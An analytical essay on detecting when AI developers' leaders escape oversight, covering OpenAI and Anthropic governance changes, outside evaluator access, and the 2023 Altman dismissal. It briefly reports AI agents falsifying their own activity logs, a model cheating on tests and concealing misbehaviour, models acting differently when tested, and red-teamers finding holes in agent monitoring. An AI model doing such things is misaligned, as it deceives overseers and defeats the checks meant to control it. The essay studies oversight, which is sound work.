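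In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 for breaching this one. Not For Private Gain compared the two documents and found that the new framework omits the duty to stop developing a model that reaches critical capability in biology, cyber operations or AI research. The new framework mostly covers released models, while the older document also covers those used internally. OpenAI "may" seek outside input under the new framework, whereas the older one commits it to working with third parties.

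The gap between the two documents is not surprising, because most companies would promise less in a document that carries penalties. The older, stronger framework also remains in force. The warning sign would be OpenAI withdrawing that framework or starting to cite only the weaker document when explaining a release.

### A test for amendments

Four questions help to tell a harmful amendment from a sensible update:

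- Does it remove a veto, a deadline, a number or a reader? A veto lets someone refuse, and a reader is a person who must receive a document. Deadlines and numbers let outsiders recognise a breach. Replacing "at least once a year" with "regularly", for example, makes it much harder to show that a review is late.
- Did the company announce it? A good announcement marks every change, so that readers do not have to compare two long documents.
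- Who approved it? Approval means little if it comes only from the people whom the amendment frees.
- Does it bind the leaders less? A change that tightens the rules for ordinary staff and exempts executives should count as a loosening.

The observer should also record any safeguards the company added, since a new veto can make up for the loss of an old one. The damage depends on which safeguards the amendment removes and whom it frees from them. Secrecy and approval by the leaders themselves are better evidence that capture is under way than the extent of the damage.

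#### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI argued that it had to restructure to raise the capital its goals required, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The old structure put a fixed cap on investors' returns, which would have limited their influence if OpenAI became extremely powerful. The new company has no such cap, and its directors are required to put the mission ahead of shareholders only on safety and security issues.

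The nonprofit kept its main vetoes. It can still appoint and remove the company's directors, and the company needs its written approval to change the mission or sell material assets. The undertakings also added disclosure requirements, including the 21 days' notice to California and an annual public report on the mission.

OpenAI published its first proposal nearly a year before completing the restructuring. The nonprofit's board had to approve the final version, and the two attorneys general reviewed it. The outside review deserves more weight than the board's approval because the nonprofit's board overlapped with the company's. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) still described the outcome as contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but called it "a substantial improvement" on the original plan.

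The restructuring plainly loosened the limits on investors and gave OpenAI's leaders more freedom in commercial decisions. It also put several safety restraints in writing, which outsiders can now check. By this test, it is weak evidence of capture. Breaking these commitments would be stronger evidence, because it would show that the restraints agreed in return for more freedom were not working.

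#### Anthropic's founder share

Anthropic justified the founder share by saying that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Without the share, they could easily have lost control to investors. Dario Amodei owns only about 2 percent of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

The share ended a veto held by outside shareholders, who can no longer outvote the founders on general matters. Before the listing, investors with preferred stock elected one of the seven directors. Now the founders' votes normally decide every seat that the Trust does not fill, and selling more ordinary stock cannot dilute those votes. If a majority of the remaining founders cannot agree, however, their votes generally follow those of the ordinary shares.

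The public first heard of the plan through a leak in September 2026, when The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* revealed that the company was asking shareholders to approve it. Anthropic described the arrangement in full in its filing the following month, before anyone bought shares in the offering. The shareholders' approval counts for more than the founders' would have, because the shareholders were giving up some of their own power.

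Anthropic's leaders are clearly less bound to their investors than before. Whether they are also less bound to the Trust depends on how its powers can be changed. Changing them previously required the support of a large majority of stockholders, who were mostly investors. If the founders now need only their employees' support, the Trust is safer from investors who want faster profits but more vulnerable to the executives it is supposed to help restrain.

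This amendment does worse on the test than OpenAI's restructuring because it gives the company's leaders a lasting voting majority and adds few new readers or deadlines. It is still only modest evidence of capture, since founders of technology companies often seek shares with such voting control before a listing. An attempt to use the founders' votes to shrink the Trust would be much stronger evidence.

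### Three questions and a record of decisions

An amendment test works only on rules that a company has written down. To find out who exercises power in practice, Rosenbacke and colleagues would have every developer answer three questions in public:

1. Which people inside the organisation have the power to refuse, and who is responsible if a decision goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what power do they have if they object?
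3. What follows once AI develops new systems too quickly for people to review them?

An acceptable answer has to include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power to call a stop, which someone must have used or tested. For the number, Rosenbacke and colleagues are most interested in how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, because a good objection can prevent a mistake before anyone has to stop a release.

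OpenAI could answer fairly well who can stop a release. It could name Kolter, cite the October 2025 memorandum and point to two formal delays, though most of the evidence came out because Kolter had to testify in a lawsuit. Its answer about outsiders would be weaker, because the memorandum does not let California's attorney general halt a release directly. The office gets notice of major changes and can take OpenAI to court over the undertakings.

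The paper also proposes that companies keep a record of each important decision, which they would have to start before acting on the decision. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who made the decision, who challenged it and what they said, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. It would also name any manager who overrode a warning.

An independent supervisor inside the company would read the whole record. The public would get a summary that names the person responsible but not those who objected, so that junior staff could speak up without harming their careers. The paper compares this protection to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker may pull to stop the factory without fear of punishment. Leaders could withhold other details from the public only for a stated reason and period.

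The record has to cover more than releases, because by the time a model is ready to ship, staff have already chosen its tests and decided which incidents were minor. It also needs entries for AI agents, since an agent can keep following an instruction after the person who gave it is no longer involved. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, an expiry date and only the permissions it needs. A separate system would log what the agent does, because the agents in the July incident falsified their own activity logs.

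Naming people could make them too cautious. Surgeons can keep their death rates low by turning away the sickest patients, and managers could likewise avoid any decision that might go wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that reviewers check whether the manager disclosed the evidence and answered the objections, however the decision turned out. They also warn that staff might record objections only after a decision, when it is too late to change it, and that a record with no consequences would achieve little.

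Captured leaders could also abuse the system by keeping perfect records of small decisions and leaving out the large ones. A safety committee could guard against this by picking a few known events each quarter, such as a model launch or a server failure, and asking for the matching entries. The entry for OpenAI's decision not to stop the test on 27 June would name the person who made the decision and anyone who objected. If OpenAI also logged when each entry reached the committee, Kolter could tell whether he had heard about the problem before or after the attack on Hugging Face.

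## Access for outside testers

A company's own records are reliable only if the staff who keep them are honest. Outside testers can gather evidence without relying on those staff, but only to the extent that the company gives them access. These testers include research groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most developers, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Access is therefore nearly all the power testers have, and company leaders can reduce it without amending a charter or dismissing anyone.

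### What outside testing consists of

Developers usually give testers remote access to a nearly finished model shortly before release. The testers give the model tasks and report how well it did. For GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI arranged outside tests of how well the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory experiments and carry out cyberattacks. Testers also review developers' risk reports and attack their monitoring systems. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

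Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss risks in a company's procedures, such as monitors that don't cover every use of a model. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises a test. Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, testers who work inside the company with access equivalent to an employee's.

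### Eight ways to narrow access

Three days is enough for an outside tester to run a standard set of tasks, but following up a strange result can take weeks. The version they test also matters, because if they examine only an early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), the released model may have abilities that no outsider has tested.

Public models refuse many dangerous requests. A tester who gets only the public version learns how well the refusals work, but little about what the model could do if someone removed them, so a thorough test also needs an unrestricted version. The tester also needs to see the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, because a model that cheats may mention it there. Deeper access would include the model's internal workings and the company's own records of training and monitoring.

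For capture, the most important access testers can have is to models that only the company's staff use. Stix and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot confidently judge the risks of such models from public evidence. A leader could also use these models without rivals or customers knowing what they can do.

The other dimensions concern the contract. A company may be able to veto a report, remove passages from it or do neither. A tester has a reason to avoid offending the company if the company pays for the work or can end it at any time.

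An observer can score each dimension as open, partial, closed or undisclosed, then score the same company's next evaluation in the same way. Points the observer cannot settle should stay unscored. The observer should not add the scores together, because sixty days of access do not make up for a veto over the findings.

The table applies the scorecard to two METR evaluations. The evidence for GPT-5 comes from Lucas Sato of METR, who listed what METR had removed from its public report. The evidence for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the summary METR (2026) published in June.

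| Dimension | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Days allowed | Unscored, though METR sent OpenAI an interim report six days before launch | Undisclosed |
| Model version | Unscored | Open: the final checkpoint |
| Unrestricted model | Unscored | Open: a "railfree" copy |
| Reasoning and internals | Partial: reasoning and a checklist of assurances | Partial: raw reasoning and answers to a risk questionnaire |
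| Internal-only models | Unscored | Closed, but OpenAI described incidents from internal use |
| Freedom to publish | Partial: METR removed some details | Partial: OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Who pays | Unscored | Undisclosed |
| Who can end the work | Unscored | Undisclosed |

The 2026 evaluation scores well on access to the model but poorly on the terms of the contract. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text, as they had for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". An observer worried about capture should base the score on that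 legal right, because an informal understanding protects the public only while the company's leaders choose to honour it.

### Shortened testing in 2025

The best-known account of narrowing access is the *Financial Times* report of April 2025 on OpenAI's shortened safety tests, which the company defended as still rigorous. That summer, OpenAI told a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of developers' safety practices that METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the US and UK government institutes had helped it check for key risks. It said outside assessors of o3, released in April, had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

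Both accounts could be true, because the newspaper reported how long testing took, while OpenAI's survey answer was about which versions testers received. A company can give testers the right version of a model but too little time to study it.

Some outside assessments have since become much longer. One at Anthropic in 2026 lasted eleven weeks, and OpenAI has agreed to one lasting four months. These assessments cover how a company trains, monitors and uses its models, so they are not evidence that testers now get more time before each launch. METR's summary for GPT-5.6 Sol omits the number of days testers had, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether testers are still as short of time as they were in 2025. A developer could easily publish that number without revealing any secrets.

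### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the field, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, both companies also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord commits them to much less than the chief executives promised, so a company could comply with it and still break its chief executive's promise.

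#### What Anthropic delivered

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove sensitive information.

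METR had already started a long assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and saw data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. It did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), so "employee-like" is a generous description of this first assessment.

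METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

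METR also used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. It accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October under older terms, shows how much the contract had improved by November. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The later team had seen far more that was worth hiding, so comparing the number of redactions would wrongly suggest that access had become worse.

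#### What OpenAI delivered

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether, during training, testing and internal use, models try to undermine the safeguards meant to control them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access.

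The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies how models work internally, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it adds little to outside scrutiny of OpenAI's leaders.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually full terms for outside testing. Transluce will spend six weeks on site from early December, without payment. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will examine the company's alignment tests and several models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use. They may ask for more access and will publicly report any refusals. They cannot publish results about internal-only models, but the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee will receive their complete findings. Transluce can also take disputes directly to that committee, so OpenAI's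 executives do not control everything the committee hears from Transluce.

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo's team and OpenAI has not approved that employee in advance, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

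These limits on conversation matter more for detecting capture than for testing a model, because a frightened employee must be able to approach an outsider without the leadership finding out. Under these terms, the leadership would find out first. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

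By early December 2026, Anthropic had delivered part of what it promised, including a long assessment with published results. OpenAI had started a limited pilot, most of which was still to come. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, and he reads this as a retreat. That may be premature, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had raised the fear that it would stop working with METR, but the company's new agreement with METR is evidence against that.

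Neither company has shown that its evaluators' access is permanent. A company can show that it will keep this promise only by continuing to give an evaluator access after the evaluator has published something unwelcome.

### Innocent reasons for narrowing

Every outsider with access to a developer's secrets is another target for thieves. In two incidents in 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality to limit the damage from theft. A developer could reasonably tighten access after such an incident, but it can also protect its secrets by having testers work on its own premises and equipment, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. Security does not explain why a company would forbid testers to publish a conclusion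 that contains no secrets.

Cost is a weaker reason at companies of this size, though not an absurd one, since embedded testers use computing power and researchers' time. Sometimes an evaluation shrinks because the tester is short of money or staff and has chosen to do something else. METR is less likely to have this problem after raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture for its evaluation, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. If a smaller, independently funded contract replaced one the company paid for, the company would score worse on days and better on who pays.

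Lawyers also have reasons for caution. A tester who sees unreleased models at a listed company may learn things that would move its share price, and a company facing lawsuits may worry that its opponents will demand a tester's notes. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. Legal risk can therefore explain a confidentiality agreement or a delay before publication, but it is a poor explanation for refusing access to testers who have already agreed to keep the model's details secret.

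A developer may also stop an outside test because it no longer measures anything useful. METR's main test estimates how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR trusted neither figure and relied partly on benchmark results from OpenAI. A company that replaced such a test with a better one of its own would have done nothing wrong.

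Outside testers are still needed even when a company's in-house tests improve, and a company that trusts its own tests should be willing to let outsiders check them. OpenAI's monitoring caught GPT-5.6 Sol concealing misbehaviour, which METR found reassuring, but two outsiders found new holes in the company's monitoring of its agents within three weeks that autumn.

The observer should ask whether each of these reasons explains the specific reduction in access. Suppose a developer cites a data leak and then moves testers to a secure room, with the same models and the same right to publish. The leak explains the move, but if the testers also lose their interviews with staff and their contact with the board, the company needs another explanation.

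### When access lapses quietly

A public dispute between a developer and a tester is often a sign that outside testing is working, even though it looks alarming. The tester has seen enough to disagree and is free to say so. In May 2026, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic later gave METR more access. A leader trying to escape scrutiny would want to avoid such a dispute, because it draws attention from directors, journalists and officials.

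Letting a tester's agreement expire is much easier than dismissing the tester, because a six-week pilot ends without anyone having to make a decision. The tester may still be bound by a confidentiality agreement and may hope to be invited back, so it has reasons to keep quiet. Its last report stays online and still reassures readers, although it describes models that the company has replaced. By the time anyone asks why there was no second report, the company may have trained several models that no outsider has examined.

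A lapse can therefore come earlier than a quarrel and do more damage, but it is also a less reliable sign of capture. Pilots often end because the testers have answered their question or found better work elsewhere. Apollo's own *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation could achieve little if testers lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It might be reasonable to end a pilot that failed in any of these ways.

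An observer can spot lapses by writing down the end dates in advance. Transluce's six weeks of access should end in mid-January 2027, and Apollo's four months will run until at least mid-March. If no successor has been announced three months after an agreement ends, the observer should record the lapse and ask both sides who decided against renewal. The observer should also record a smaller successor, with a new scorecard beside the old one.

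When testers publish regularly, their past publications provide a baseline. METR's list of updates shows a review or test of Anthropic's systems at least every five months between October 2025 and November 2026, so an eight-month gap would stand out even if neither organisation mentioned it.

Testers could help observers by negotiating the right to announce that their access has ended or shrunk. If that right outlasted the contract, a tester could publish one sentence every three months saying whether it still had access, and a company could not end the arrangement unnoticed. Apollo and Transluce can already explain the limits of their work in public. Transluce will record its conditions using AEF-1, a standard METR (2025) helped to write for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

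## Which signs come before open defiance

An observer who knew which signs of capture usually appear first could watch those most closely and, when a later sign appeared, roughly estimate how much time was left. Nobody has followed enough AI developers through capture to establish an order, so the best statistical evidence comes from democracies in decline. The best-documented case at a developer is OpenAI's dispute of November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and agreed within five days to take him back.

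### How democracies lose their checks

*Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022) covers all 69 completed cases between 1900 and 2021 in which a democracy went into substantial and sustained decline. Democracy ended in 62 of them and survived in seven. The study uses 31 measures of government accountability. Seven concern other state institutions, such as courts and the legislature, 13 concern the media and civil society, and 11 concern elections and parties.

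To find the order, they used pairwise domination analysis, a method from evolutionary biology that compares two measures at a time. If both start high and end low, the one that is higher for most of the time in between probably fell later. That measure "dominates" the other. Here is an invented country, with 4 as the best score:

| Stage | Oversight | Press | Elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
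| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The press scores higher than oversight in three of the five stages, which is more than half, so the press dominates oversight, and oversight fell before the press. Elections dominate both. A measure's final score is the number of measures that dominate it minus the number it dominates, so a higher score means an earlier fall. Oversight scores 2, the press 0 and elections −2.

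On average, oversight by other institutions declined first, then the media and civil society, then elections. The researchers had expected the media and civil society to decline first, because Juan Linz's 1978 study of failed democracies describes governments that begin by restricting liberties to contain extremists. The timing of the groups also overlapped. Harassment of journalists was among the earliest measures to worsen, along with oversight of the executive, while the right to vote was among the last.

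The order varied with a country's history. Where democracy was well established, the media and civil society tended to suffer earlier, perhaps because the courts and legislature were harder to attack. In younger democracies, the independence of courts and election officials declined earlier. Oversight and elections have also declined sooner in cases since 1994 than in previous ones. The revised version, *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025), covers 63 cases up to 2022 and finds the same general order.

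The method ignores elapsed time because it counts any run of years without a change in any of the 31 measures as a single stage. A country that lost its checks in two years looks the same as one that lost them in twenty, so the results provide no lead times for a warning system. The method also compares levels, so a measure that was already low when the decline began can look as if it fell early. Similarly, a company board that was badly informed from the start could be mistaken for one that lost access to information early.

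### Does an early loss of oversight predict the outcome?

In the 2022 version, three measures fell earlier in the democracies that broke down than in those that survived: oversight of the executive, the legislature's ability to investigate, and the autonomy of the body that runs elections. Sato and colleagues suggested these might be warning signs.

The evidence for this is thin. Ninety percent of cases ended in breakdown, so breakdown usually followed whichever measure fell first. The comparison also depends on only seven survivors. If 40 of the 62 breakdowns and three of the seven survivors began with a loss of oversight, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, and an early loss of oversight would raise the probability of breakdown from 90 to 93 percent. With one more such survivor, the ratio would drop to 1.1.

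The abstract of the 2025 version omits this finding and describes the order as "remarkably similar" whether or not democracy survived. An observer should therefore use the order to decide where to look, not as a forecast. Every country in the study was already in decline, so the results also don't show how often a healthy democracy loses a little oversight and recovers.

### From a state to a company

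At a developer, the board, any trustees and the oversight teams do roughly what courts and legislatures do in a state. Outside testers, journalists and outspoken employees resemble the media and civil society. Votes for directors resemble elections, and whoever nominates directors resembles the body that runs elections. If companies followed the same order as states, the board and oversight teams would first lose information and the means to investigate, then testers and critics would lose access, and the voting rules would change last.

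A leader would have good reasons to follow this order. The board is the most immediate threat to a chief executive, and nobody outside sees what it reads. Changing the voting rules requires a formal amendment and usually other people's consent, which is easier to get from directors who have stopped asking questions.

But the comparison with states fails in several places. In a state, a leader who controls the legislature still has to stand for election. A nonprofit has no owners, and OpenAI's directors in 2023 chose their own successors, so anyone who controlled that board would also have chosen its future members. Outside testers are weaker than a free press because they need the developer's permission to do their work. They could easily lose access before the directors notice any change in the briefings they receive.

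Employees are the biggest difference between a company and a country, because a company's staff can all resign over a weekend if another company will hire them, while a country's citizens can rarely all leave at once. Staff can use the threat of resigning against the chief executive or the board.

Experts can rate a country's courts from public rulings, but a company's board papers are secret. Outsiders are therefore least able to see the losses that should come first at a company.

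### OpenAI in the year before the dismissal

In 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the whole company and could dismiss its chief executive. Most accounts of the preceding year come from directors who voted to dismiss him or from reporters who interviewed insiders, so they lean towards one side.

The earliest complaints concern what the board was told. In winter 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the committee had approved only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors.

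Toner says the board learned about ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. She said on a podcast that Altman had withheld information and misrepresented events at the company for years (Fortune, 2024). At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, she said the ChatGPT episode had not surprised her because she was "used to the board not being very informed" (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). Directors who are used to getting little information may not notice when the amount drops, which is a good reason for them to log what they receive.

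According to thezvi in *OpenAI #12*, OpenAI's board once had nine members, five of them loyal to Altman, and three of those five left without being replaced. By the summer of 2023, six directors remained.

Empty board seats made Altman's dismissal possible. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, testified in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). With six directors left, four votes were enough, and Sutskever's was one of them. An observer who only counted vacancies would have concluded that the board's check on Altman was weakening when the board was about to dismiss him. Recording which side each departing director was likely to take is more useful.

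That summer a director learned by chance that OpenAI's Startup Fund was apparently not paying out to its intended investors, according to Futurism's *Trial by Fire*. The board found out only months later that Altman owned the fund. He said this was temporary and for tax reasons.

Executives also had less contact with directors. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had complained about Altman's management. According to thezvi's summary of the *Journal*'s account, Altman responded by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the board.

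In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. According to the same account, Altman told Sutskever that another director, Tasha McCauley, thought Toner should leave the board over it, though McCauley had not said this. Like Altman, Sutskever objected to the article. He considered it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported Toner's removal.

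The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence about Altman. He sent them a 52-page memo based mostly on screenshots from Murati, using a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

### From dismissal to reinstatement

Trial exhibits described by Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, and the company's own announcements give the following sequence for November 2023:

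- 16 November: Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive.
- 17 November: The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, in a statement published by OpenAI (2023). It also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman, and he quit in protest. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, heard only at the last minute, according to Techzine.
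- 18 and 19 November: Directors briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. On the Sunday the board said that it stood by its decision, and it chose an outsider, Emmett Shear, to replace Murati.
- 20 November: Hundreds of employees had signed a letter asking the board to resign. More than 750 eventually signed, threatening to join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too.
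- 21 November: The board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman.
- 29 November: Altman formally returned. OpenAI named a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, with a non-voting observer from Microsoft. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

### What the review and the trial added

On 8 December Taylor and Summers hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review the dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published the following March, the old board had acted within its discretion and had stated its reasons accurately. Those reasons were a loss of trust in Altman, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

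The summary also criticised the old board for acting quickly, without a full inquiry, advance notice to key stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board then gave him back his seat.

OpenAI released no written report, so outsiders have only a summary from a committee of the board that had replaced the one under review. Six people involved in the inquiry said it seemed designed to limit transparency, according to Techzine. Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", as quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024).

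Most of the participants later testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit. In a video deposition reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley described "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour and said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She also testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board was meaningfully overseeing the business. Her testimony suggests that at least some directors had noticed their oversight weakening before they acted.

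Murati accused Altman of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But she called her concerns "completely management related", which supports the review's finding that the dispute was not about safety.

Sutskever's deposition weakened the case he had made in 2023. In his memo, he said that Altman had misreported a lawyer's opinion on whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. Sutskever admitted in the deposition that he had never asked the lawyer and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He had taken Murati's word for this and much else, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". According to the *Journal*'s account, the lawyer denied giving the opinion, so Sutskever may have been right about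 this even though he hadn't checked.

On 18 May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The court therefore never decided whose account was correct.

### Two readings of the outcome

On one reading, OpenAI's leaders overrode the board. The directors had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman and used it, but within five days he was returning and most of them were leaving. Much of the pressure came from the people whose authority was at stake. McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Field quotes text messages in which Altman told Murati that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had rejected a "configuration" that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to accept. Thezvi argues that Altman was willing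 to destroy the company and the directors were not, and that the board's power to dismiss him has meant little since.

On the other reading, staff and investors rejected a badly explained decision. The directors gave the public one vague sentence about candour. By the *Journal*'s account, they asked Murati to replace Altman without telling her why they had dismissed him. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the reasons and called the dismissal "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Sutskever himself said an inexperienced board had rushed the process. The employees who threatened to leave were entitled to do so, and Altman offered in one message to "just walk away" if that would help.

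The board's mistakes better explain how fast it collapsed. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and her public support for the board might have changed what her colleagues did. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". But poor communication in November does not explain why directors had been learning important facts late, or by accident, for a year. If their accounts are accurate, the board was a weak check before it made those mistakes.

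Salib argued in May 2024 that the resignations of safety researchers that spring made it harder to dismiss the dispute as ordinary corporate politics. But the resignations are weak evidence about what caused the dispute, because the researchers may have left over its outcome.

Altman's firing and return at OpenAI did not involve open defiance in the strict sense, because he left when the board told him to and the directors themselves agreed to bring him back. Whether it amounted to capture depends on whether later boards could restrain him. The nonprofit's safety committee has since delayed releases, so one check works at least some of the time. But no later board has tried to dismiss him, and nobody knows whether one could.

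### How much outsiders could see

If 21 November 2023 is when the old board lost its power to act, we can measure how long before then each event in the table happened. We assume that the directors' accounts are correct.

| Event | Time before 21 November 2023 | When the public could learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Directors hear of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter | About 12 months | May 2024 |
| Altman misstates safety approvals for GPT-4 | About 11 months | March 2025, in detail |
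| Three directors have left and nobody has replaced them | At least 4 months | As each one left |
| A director finds a problem with the Startup Fund | 3 to 5 months | After the dispute |
| Toner criticises OpenAI in an article | About 1 month | At once |
| Altman tries to have Toner removed | About 1 month | After the dismissal |

Insiders had about a year of warning, but outsiders had only the board vacancies and one article, and could easily have misread both. The vacancies turned out to help the directors who wanted Altman gone, and an article by a critical director looks like a sign that dissent is safe. The most informative signs became public too late to help anyone protect the board.

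These lead times come from one company, and people picked out the events in hindsight. Directors at many companies could probably list a year of late briefings and irritating surprises that led to nothing. The figures also date from a time when development was slower. A developer that now trains several generations of models in a year could take many more irreversible steps in the same time.

### A tentative order

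The table combines evidence from states and from the OpenAI case. Each confidence rating applies to a sign's place in the order, not to how strongly the sign points to capture.

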